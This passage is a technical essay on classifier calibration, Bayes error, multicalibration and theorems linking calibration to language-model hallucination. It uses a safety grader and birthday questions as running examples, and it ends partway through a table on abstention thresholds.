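The bound is about averages. The best verdict on any one reply has a 70% chance of being right. If the outcomes are independent, the number of errors in 100 replies will usually fall between 21 and 39, and the chance of no errors is 0.7 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 10 million billion.

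### Which premise carries the weight

Suppose an overconfident grader reports 99% on the same 100 replies. It calls every reply "harmful" and is also wrong about 30 times. The bound applies to every classifier that has the same information, calibrated or not. Calibration lets evaluators predict the error rate from the reports. They would expect 30 errors if the grader reported 70% on these replies, but only one if it reported 99%. The invented grader that marked 200 replies at 10%, 50 at 60% and 100 at 90% would make 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 errors if evaluators forced it to give verdicts, as its probabilities imply.

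Without the demand for a verdict, no errors follow. The grader can report 70% on all 100 replies, or pass all 100 to a person, and it will have given no wrong verdicts. It will have given no right ones either, and whether that is a good bargain depends on how the evaluators score errors and abstentions. (A related theorem covers models that generate text, whose output is already an answer.)

Better information also removes the errors, even if the grader must still give a verdict on every reply. Suppose the evaluators let it read each user's earlier conversations, and these show which 70 replies are harmful and which 30 are not. The grader then reports 100% for the 70 and 0% for the 30. It is still calibrated, but its expected number of errors has fallen from 30 to zero.

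*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) defines this kind of improvement exactly. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who saw only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second by replacing each forecast at random according to fixed odds, and the imitation would still be calibrated. The most refined forecaster is always certain and always right, and the least refined always gives the base rate.

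One theorem they present implies that refinement never raises the minimum error rate. If one forecaster is at least as refined as another, the average of any convex function of its forecasts is at least as high. The minimum error rate is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is concave, so refinement can only lower it or leave it unchanged. It can stay the same even when the information has improved, as these four calibrated graders show.

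| Reports on the 100 replies | Expected errors under the best verdicts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 30 | 0.21 |
| 80% on half, 60% on half | 30 | 0.20 |
| 100% on half, 40% on half | 20 | 0.12 |
| 100% on 70, 0% on 30 | 0 | 0 |

The grader that reports 80% for some replies and 60% for others uses more information than the one that reports 70% for every reply, and it gets a better Brier score. But every reply is still more likely than not to be harmful, so no verdict changes. Extra information reduces forced errors only when it moves the probability for some items to the other side of 50%.

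### Uncertainty in the world and ignorance in the model

Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish two reasons a model might assign a probability of 70%. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process that produces the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited information about that process. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, if the exact probability of each class for an item were known, there would be no epistemic uncertainty about the item, even if one of those probabilities were 70%. More training examples should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

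The Bayes error is the part of a classifier's error that more examples of the same kind can't remove. A grader that has seen few replies about cleaning products may make further errors because its estimates are poor. For example, it may put the chance that a reply is harmful at 70% when only 20% of replies with those features are harmful. Training on more such replies would fix that.

*JUCAL* points out that developers can still reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features of each item. The user's earlier conversations are one such feature. They would separate the 70 from the 30, which no number of further replies could do without them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the usual practice of defining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by whether they can be reduced. It cites earlier work by Baan and colleagues, who treated an uncertainty's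 source and its reducibility as separate questions. This approach seems more useful for forced verdicts, where what matters is whether anyone can get the missing information to the classifier before it has to answer.

Outcomes alone often can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, imagine two worlds in which the only information about a day is its date. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so every day's chance of rain is 0 or 1. No amount of weather data would distinguish the two worlds. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the same point about training, where a high loss may mean that nature is random or that it follows rules too complex for the models the developer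 is searching.

Methods meant to separate uncertainty due to a model's limitations from randomness in the data can mislead. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that when a model is systematically biased, common methods count some of that bias as randomness in the data. Developers who trusted such an estimate could conclude that a class of items was inherently unpredictable when a better model would have classified them correctly.

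Labeling each reply more than once can help show whether a classifier's 70% reflects variation among reviewers or information the classifier lacks. If each reply has a 70% chance of striking a reviewer as harmful, two independent reviewers will agree on only 58% of the replies (0.7² + 0.3²). If each reply has a settled answer that reviewers can see and the classifier can't, they will agree on all of them. However, reviewers' disagreement measures their own uncertainty, which may not match the classifier's.

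The image dataset CIFAR-10 shows how large the mismatch can be. Its creators searched the internet for pictures using words such as "cat", shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people filter out wrong labels. Other researchers later asked about 50 people to label each shrunken test image. The spread of those answers should estimate the Bayes error, but for the task of telling animals from other objects, the estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing classifier, which was wrong on only 0.05% of the images. No classifier can beat the Bayes error except by luck, so the estimate was too high. Ushio and colleagues explain that the original labels behave as if people had assigned them before the images were shrunk, when the task was easier. The later labellers' disagreement therefore overstated the uncertainty in the original labels, which determines the Bayes error.

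### Calibrated overall, misleading on each half

A calibrated classifier need not report the best probability available, although the argument also assumes that it does. Suppose a grader reports a 70% chance of harm for each of 100 replies. Half of them give exact quantities of each chemical and are always harmful. The other half give no quantities and are harmful 40% of the time. Overall, 70% are harmful, so the grader is calibrated, but its report is 30 percentage points too low for the replies with quantities and 30 points too high for the rest.

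If the evaluators rely on the report alone, they will mark all 100 replies as harmful and expect 30 errors. Someone who noticed the quantities could mark the second half as harmless and expect 20. The average of min(*r*, 1 − *r*) over a calibrated classifier's reports *r* is the lowest error rate for anyone who has only the reports. It can be well above the lowest rate for someone who can examine the items. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally common classes that anyone could tell apart perfectly. A classifier that reports 50% for every item is calibrated, and its reports imply that half of all verdicts must be wrong, although the true Bayes error is zero.

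*Beyond calibration* (2022) says that people often confuse calibrated scores with the true probabilities of individual items, when each score is only the average of the true probabilities of the items that receive it. The paper constructs a calibrated classifier whose score differs from the true probability on every item, even though all its verdicts are the best possible. Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree. Gopalan and Hu note that one may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%. Each is right about how often it rains on the days it gives that forecast, but these are different sets of days.

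Evaluators can expose an uninformative forecaster by testing calibration on a subset of the forecasts. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated overall but not on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. A forecaster who knew each day's weather in advance would be calibrated both overall and on those days.

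Only some subsets make a fair test of calibration. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who updates a single consistent set of beliefs each day must be certain of being calibrated, in the long run, on every endless sequence of test days chosen in advance. The choice of a day may depend on anything known by the day before, including past forecasts and weather. It can't depend on that day's own outcome, because an examiner could then pick only dry days and find that it never rained, whatever the forecasts. Someone who picks out the 30 harmless replies afterwards and complains that the grader gave them all 70% is making the same mistake. The complaint is valid only if something the grader could observe set those replies apart beforehand.

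### Calibration within many groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which turns subset testing into a training goal. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, to within a small tolerance, inside every group. The groups can overlap, but each must contain at least a set share of the population, and membership must be simple to compute from an item's data.

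Multicalibration was motivated by concern about discrimination. A lender's model might give every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community, but it harms the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, so it rules this out whenever one of those groups consists of the members who would repay.

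The training procedure looks for a group and a reported value where the average outcome doesn't match the report, corrects the report there, and repeats. For the 100 replies about chemicals, it would proceed as follows:

1. Among the replies reported at 70%, those with exact quantities are harmful 100% of the time, so the procedure raises their reports to 100%.
2. The replies still reported at 70% are harmful 40% of the time, so it lowers their reports to 40%.

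Each correction lowers the average Brier score by the share of items affected times the square of the gap, here 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, so two corrections lower it from 0.21 to 0.12. The procedure has to stop because the score can't fall below zero and every correction lowers it by at least a fixed amount.

Suppose a multicalibrated grader gives some replies a 70% chance of being harmful, and 70% of them are harmful both inside and outside some group. Among these replies, knowing whether a reply belongs to that group doesn't help separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If this holds for every group in the collection and every reported value, no yes-or-no rule based on one of those groups can make fewer errors than the grader's own best forced verdicts, apart from the tolerance. Gopalan and Hu describe a broader theorem, under which predictions that are multicalibrated for a rich enough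 collection do about as well as the best rule in a comparison class for a whole family of losses.

So multicalibration narrows the gap between a calibrated report and the best available probability, but how far depends on which groups it covers. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a number of labelled examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Its computing time, however, generally grows with the number of groups itself, and 20 yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million combinations. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that in practice the guarantee covers only the groups that someone specified in advance or that the procedure happened to check.

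### What remains unknown about a single item

In practice, adding ever smaller groups does not guarantee the right probability for each item. If every item formed its own group, a perfectly multicalibrated predictor would have to report each item's true probability, but nobody can learn such a predictor from realistic data, since most items occur once and have one outcome. Roth and colleagues point out that when groups are large enough to measure, two models can both be multicalibrated and still disagree sharply about many individuals.

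They also show that such disagreements needn't last. Suppose two graders differ by at least 20 points on a tenth of all replies. One of them must give the higher number on at least half of those replies. In that group, their average predictions differ by at least 20 points, so at least one grader's average must be off by 10 points or more from the actual share of harmful replies, which reviewers can measure. Correcting that grader's predictions on the group lowers its Brier score, and the process can continue until the two graders almost agree on almost every reply.

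Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement, not truth. In their example where God fixed the rainy days in advance, every day's true chance of rain was 0 or 1, but two forecasters could both settle on 50% and never learn this. If the models end up within one percentage point of each other for 99% of people, someone they call Kasey may be in the other 1%, and Roth and colleagues can then guarantee nothing about Kasey's true probability. Since there are few such people, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. For a safety grader, that would mean abstaining on the replies where equally good graders disagree.

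### Is 60% an error when the answer is "no"?

A classifier that never gives a verdict might still be wrong in another sense. Suppose it reports a 60% chance that a reply is harmful, and the reply turns out to be harmless. People disagree about whether the report was an error.

Dawid wrote in 1982 that a probability forecast is usually best thought of as an estimate of the event itself, coded as 1 or 0, and not of some underlying "true" probability. A forecast of 0.6 for an event that doesn't happen is then off by 0.6. DeGroot and Fienberg likewise say a forecaster can make two types of error, giving a high probability of rain on a dry day or a low one on a wet day. On this view, every probability other than 0 or 1 is off by some amount, so even a calibrated classifier must err to some degree on its hard items, whether or not it gives a verdict.

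The opposing view is that a forecast is faulty only if it misuses the information available at the time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this view with a story about two cities. A year ahead, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were as sunny as B's, so the forecaster should not have been so pessimistic about them. But nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, so the forecasts were as good as they could be.

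Dawid's later paper partly supports this view. He argues that a probability is valid relative to a body of information, so 60% can be a valid forecast even for an event that was already determined. But he also denies that individual events have objective probabilities. If he is right, a defender of the 60% can't claim that it matched the reply's true chance of being harmful, and must instead point to the grader's record across many replies, tested on fairly chosen subsets.

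Dawid gives the example of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. President Obama, who had to decide whether to order it, said afterwards that the evidence of bin Laden's presence had left "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, so the 55% estimate was off by 45 points, but that doesn't show that the advisers should have been more confident. If the house had been empty, the same estimate would have been off by 55 points and might have been just as reasonable.

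The two views are compatible because one concerns how far the forecast was from what happened, and the other concerns how well the forecaster used the evidence. Over many items, the size of the misses shows who is better informed, but a single miss can't show whether the forecaster used the evidence well.

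## Whether a calibrated text generator must produce falsehoods

A language model turns its probabilities into statements instead of reporting them. It gives a probability to every possible next word, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats until the text is complete. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, it can reasonably give each of the 365 dates the same probability. But it then prints one of them, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

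In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Sampling can produce more errors than always giving the likeliest answer, just as the grader that answered "harmful" at random on 70% of replies made more errors than the one that always answered "harmful". For the unknown birthday, though, every date is equally likely to be right.

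### Facts that appear only once

The claim that calibration itself leads to falsehoods comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They start from the fact that the same probabilities can be used to predict text or to generate it. Their example is a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor, such as a phone keyboard that suggests words, should give them some probability. But one that a model makes up will almost certainly be false. Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for prediction.

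Kalai and Vempala define calibration for whole pieces of information, not single words. Suppose a model produces each of 1,000 statements about people's lunches with probability 0.01%, so that together they make up 10% of its output. The model is calibrated on this group if the group also makes up 10% of what people write. If only five of the statements are true and people write only those five, the model can still be calibrated, although 99.5% of its output from the group is false.

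How often this happens depends on how much true information the training data left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which Good published in 1953. If a tenth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, then about a tenth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook. For a language model, the corresponding figure is the monofact rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99%,

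hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − two small terms.

One small term is 7/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training documents, or 0.007 for a million. The other is 300 times the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones, which is tiny when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths.

The proof assumes that each training document contains at most one fact and no errors. It also assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The second assumption is roughly right for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to new sums. Kalai and Vempala say their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because later stages of training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated.

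### Writing an answer and checking one

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. It covers all kinds of errors, and it allows for questions and for "I don't know" as a valid response. Its central idea is that a model that can write valid answers can also be used to check them, so a model that is bad at checking answers must also be bad at writing them.

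Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The checking task, which the paper calls "is it valid?", is a classification problem. Half the test items are texts drawn from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from *E*. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training. It labels a text valid if its probability of producing that text is above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise.

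Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is erroneous. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so doubling its weight gives 1/|*E*|. The model produces each of these errors with a probability greater than 1/|*E*|. Its output therefore contains at least twice as much error here as the classifier makes mistakes.
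2. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier labels as errors. Valid texts fill half the test, so doubling the weight of these mistakes gives the share of training text that lies below the threshold. Call this share *b*.
3. By the definition of *δ*, at least *b* − *δ* of the model's output also lies below the threshold. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The remainder, at least *b* − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*|, consists of errors.
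4. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

Theorem 2 extends this to models that answer questions. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid answers any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The threshold becomes 1 divided by that second number.

For example, a model might have to name a date whenever someone asks for a birthday. It has memorised the answers to 80% of the questions and gives every date an equal chance for the other 20%. Each question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. When the model hasn't memorised a birthday, it gives the correct date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects that date. Such dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.10. The model's output matches the training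 text above the threshold, so *δ* is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.20 − 1/364, or about 0.197. The actual rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

A model may check badly because it lacks facts or because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

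When every question has exactly one right answer and the model cannot abstain, a further theorem drops *δ*. The example is a trigram model, which chooses each word based only on the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however well calibrated it is.

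### What *δ* measures

Since *δ* is subtracted from the bound, the theorem forces errors only on models whose *δ* is small. The reason to expect a small *δ* after pretraining comes from log loss. Let *a* be the share of training text above the threshold and *m* the share of the model's output above it, so that *δ* = |*m* − *a*|. Now multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

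log(1 − *m* + *ms*) − *a* log *s*.

At *s* = 1 the slope of this expression is *m* − *a*, so *δ* is the size of the slope. If *δ* isn't zero, some small change to *s* would lower the loss. Suppose 80% of training text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does. Then *δ* is 0.1, and multiplying the upper probabilities by about 1.7 would lower the loss by about 0.026. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it during training. This is Błasiok and colleagues' argument about relabelling, reduced to a single adjustable number.

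A small *δ* is a very weak form of calibration. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a *δ* of zero, even though it has learned nothing, because no text in its output or the training data lies above the threshold. Anyone with access to the training data and the model's probabilities can estimate *δ* by sampling training text and model output and comparing the share of each that lies above the threshold.

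The usual evidence that pretrained models are calibrated does not measure *δ* directly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala reprint the graphs but point out that they show the model's confidence in options A to D, not the calibration of facts it generates. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to measuring *δ* because they covered free answers, but they tested a model's confidence in its most common answer. The case for a small *δ* therefore rests mainly on the argument from the loss.

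### Escaping the bound by abstaining

Suppose the training data contain answers to a share *α* of questions and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because of the model's *δ*. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 and every actual answer a probability of 0, so all of its output lies above the threshold, but only 1 − *α* of the training text does. Its *δ* is therefore 1 − (1 − *α*) = *α*.

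As a classifier, this model rejects every true answer, and true answers make up *α*/2 of the test. Doubling that gives *α*, which *δ* cancels exactly, so the lower bound on the model's error rate falls below zero. Miscalibration therefore lets the model avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require. Pretraining would never produce this model, because log loss is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to answers that occur.

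A more useful model abstains only when it has to. Each model in the table gets the same birthday questions, 20% of which are about strangers. In the training data, 90% of the responses to questions about each person give an answer and 10% abstain. The first two models have memorised the other 80% of birthdays, and they answer or abstain in those same proportions when asked about them.

| Model | Right answers | Errors | Abstentions | *δ* |
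|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses strangers' birthdays 90% of the time | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" about strangers | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.18 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

Most people would prefer the second model to the first. It gives nearly all the same right answers and abstains wherever the first was wrong, and its *δ* rises by as much as its error rate falls. Kalai and colleagues had made the same point in the preprint with a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated as a model of text.

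Adding more abstentions to the training data does not by itself produce the second model. The first model learned from data in which 10% of the answers are abstentions, and it abstains at the same rate. But the abstentions in the data do not fall on the questions that this model can't answer.

### The singleton rate

Theorem 3 replaces the misclassification rate with something that developers can count. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so that no pattern connects them. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the *N* training examples, and the singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. If every question has at least *k* wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%,

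error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once. As with the birds, the singletons only serve to estimate how common the missing cases are.

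The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training gives no information about the answer to a question that the training data left unanswered. The correct answer could therefore be picked at random after training without changing the result. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the possible dates, it is then wrong on these questions half the time on average in the checking test. Doubling that half gives the full share of unanswered questions, which is close to the singleton rate.

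The supplement also describes a calibrated model, the first in the table, whose error rate is no higher than the theorem requires, apart from small terms. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random. With probability at least 99%, its error rate is at most *sr* − *sr*/(*K* + 1) + 13/√*N*, where *K* is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the two bounds are as follows.

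| Training examples | Lower bound when *δ* = 0 | Upper bound for the matching model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The "at least 20%" is thus an approximation that becomes good only with a lot of data.

The singleton rate varies widely between kinds of fact. Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely make them. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are full of details that appear only once, so their singleton rate is high. Kalai and Vempala note that the rate often stays the same as a dataset grows when a few items are very common and most are rare, as is typical of language.

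### Experimental tests

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 samples of film facts, with each fact listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

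A perfectly calibrated model should have hallucinated almost all the time at the top of that range. These models were not perfectly calibrated, and their miscalibration, which lowers the bound, grew with the monofact rate. The results fit the theory. But when Miao and Kearns tried to treat the bound as an exact formula, the coefficients varied with the type of model, its size and the data, so developers can't calculate a hallucination rate from a count of rare facts alone.

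In the second experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made models miscalibrated by counting a small part of the training data twice. This made a bigram model overconfident about those facts but left the monofact rate unchanged. Counting about 6% of the examples twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they counted all the examples twice, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

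They then fine-tuned four small transformer language models on synthetic biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in the smallest model, T5-small. The model's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

With two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect. So miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible without guaranteeing it. All four models were small and old by the standards of 2026, and the biographies were artificial. (The journal lists Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, as the paper's reviewers.)

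### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, but any large collection of internet text contains some. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to lead to more falsehoods, because models also repeat the falsehoods they read. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious and allow that some complications of real text could lower the minimum rate of hallucination. For example, models might hallucinate less when a document contains several facts.

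Another assumption is that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and again expect higher error rates without it. But error rates could also be lower. If users mostly ask about famous people, a model may make far fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

*δ* measures calibration at only one threshold, so the lower bound also applies to any model that is calibrated in a stricter sense that includes this threshold. A stricter requirement wouldn't raise the minimum in Theorem 3 by much, because the matching model has a *δ* of zero at every threshold. But a small *δ* is no evidence that a model is well calibrated in general.

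The most important limit is that the argument for a small *δ* covers only pretraining. The inequality itself holds for every language model, including one trained further with reinforcement learning. But further training no longer aims only to match the training text, so *δ* can grow and the bound can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models," and even then the claim depends on the base model being calibrated. They argue separately that models still guess after further training because most tests reward it.

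### Other explanations

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They say that a model innovates if it produces a statement that was not in its training data. Suppose there are at most *K* true statements and |*U*| unseen ones, all equally likely to be true. Any particular unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most *K*/|*U*|, which is tiny. A model that spreads its new statements widely will therefore produce mostly falsehoods, and if it concentrates on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

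Miscalibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. The model can do this by saying "I don't know" or by copying training documents word for word. A model that is miscalibrated because it produces too many new statements would hallucinate more.

This result shows how much the original framework assumes. In that framework, a statement counts as true only if it could have come from the source of the training text, and nothing can make one new statement more credible than another. But people and models often produce true new sentences by reasoning and following rules. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no "*semantic* notion of truth", and suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. They also trained simple models on about 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation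 and hallucination rose together. However, they counted a text as a "hallucination" if the judges didn't think it could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false facts.

Invented books and articles need a different explanation. Most publications appear many times on the internet, in catalogues, reading lists and their authors' CVs, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet false references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store every reference, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) develops a similar idea mathematically.

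Guo and Li study a model whose only constraint is memory. The training data are perfect, the facts form a fixed list, every other statement counts as false, and the model may abstain. Its task is to assign a confidence that a given statement is on the list. They prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, the best use of limited memory under log loss is to give high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being slightly unsure about everything, would use memory less efficiently.

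In a simple case, a system that accepts every fact, and accepts a falsehood with probability *ε*, needs about log₂(1/*ε*) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about one falsehood in a thousand. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, it accepts about a thousand per fact. Another 10 bits per fact would reduce this to about one. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small transformers they trained on random strings, and in larger models they fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and on ISBNs (book identifiers).

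The singleton theorem concerns facts that the model never saw, whereas this result concerns facts that it saw but could not store exactly. Letting the model search a database helps with the facts it saw, even if the database contains only the training data, but search can't supply a birthday that nobody recorded.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves a broader result, that no model can avoid hallucination on every query while keeping certain other desirable properties. The result is conditional and applies in particular when a query makes the model's components compete over the same facts.

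*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that a model must give wrong answers to some inputs when the set of possible inputs is infinite, but proves that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of this arbitrarily small. That agrees with the singleton theorem, whose bound disappears when training covers nearly everything that users will ask. The proof shows that such data and algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could realistically assemble them.

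### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", where aligned models are those that developers have trained further to behave as intended. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) seems to contradict them, because it treats hallucination, along with several other faults, as a form of miscalibration and calls for developers to make calibration a main target of training and evaluation.

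The disagreement is mostly about what "calibration" means. *δ* compares how often a model writes something with how often it appears in the training text, while the other paper is about whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can do badly on *δ* and still have well-matched confidence.

The model that answers "I don't know" about every stranger is an example. Its *δ* is 0.18 because it abstains more often than its training text does. If asked how likely its answers are to be right, it can correctly give 100% for the birthdays it has memorised. If asked whether a certain stranger was born on 3 July, it can give a probability of one in 365, which will be correct over many strangers. These stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and the model never had to invent a date. The guessing model could state the same probabilities, but it would still give false birthdays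 in 18% of its replies.

Stating its confidence also lets a model give an uncertain answer without committing to it. If it has some evidence for 3 July, it can write that it is about 60% sure the date is 3 July. Over many such answers, about 40% of the dates will be wrong, but the reader knows to expect errors. This works less well when the model has no evidence. Kalai and colleagues give the unnatural example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A plain "I don't know" is more useful in that case.

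Testing a model's stated confidence can't replace counting its false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time, so its calibration error is zero. Another model also reports 0% confidence each time but answers every question correctly. It never hallucinates, and its calibration error is 100%.

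## How scoring and thresholds decide when guessing pays

In the birthday example, one model usually guesses strangers' birthdays and the other always says "I don't know" about them. If only right answers count, both score about 72%, with the guesser 0.05 percentage points ahead because one in 365 of its invented dates is correct. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer lowers the guesser's score to about 54 points per 100 questions and leaves the other model at 72.

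Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the error penalty. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from giving it. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only when this is above zero, which means

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*.

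| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected points from an answer with *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The first row is accuracy scoring, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer's expected score is then *p*, so a guess never does worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Some response must be right, so at least one has a positive chance of earning the point. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search is inconclusive.

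### Chow's rule

The threshold rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. The best policy is to classify an item only if the probability of its most likely class is at least a threshold *t*. Raising the threshold slightly above *t* rejects extra items that each had about a 1 − *t* chance of being misclassified. Chow could therefore calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold.

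In the invented example of a safety grader that marked 350 replies, the grader's best verdict has a 90% chance of being right on 300 replies and a 60% chance on the other 50. Passing those 50 to a person would avoid about 20 wrong verdicts from the grader but also give up about 30 right ones.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score, *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on every reply | 300 | 50 | 300 | 250 | 150 | −150 |
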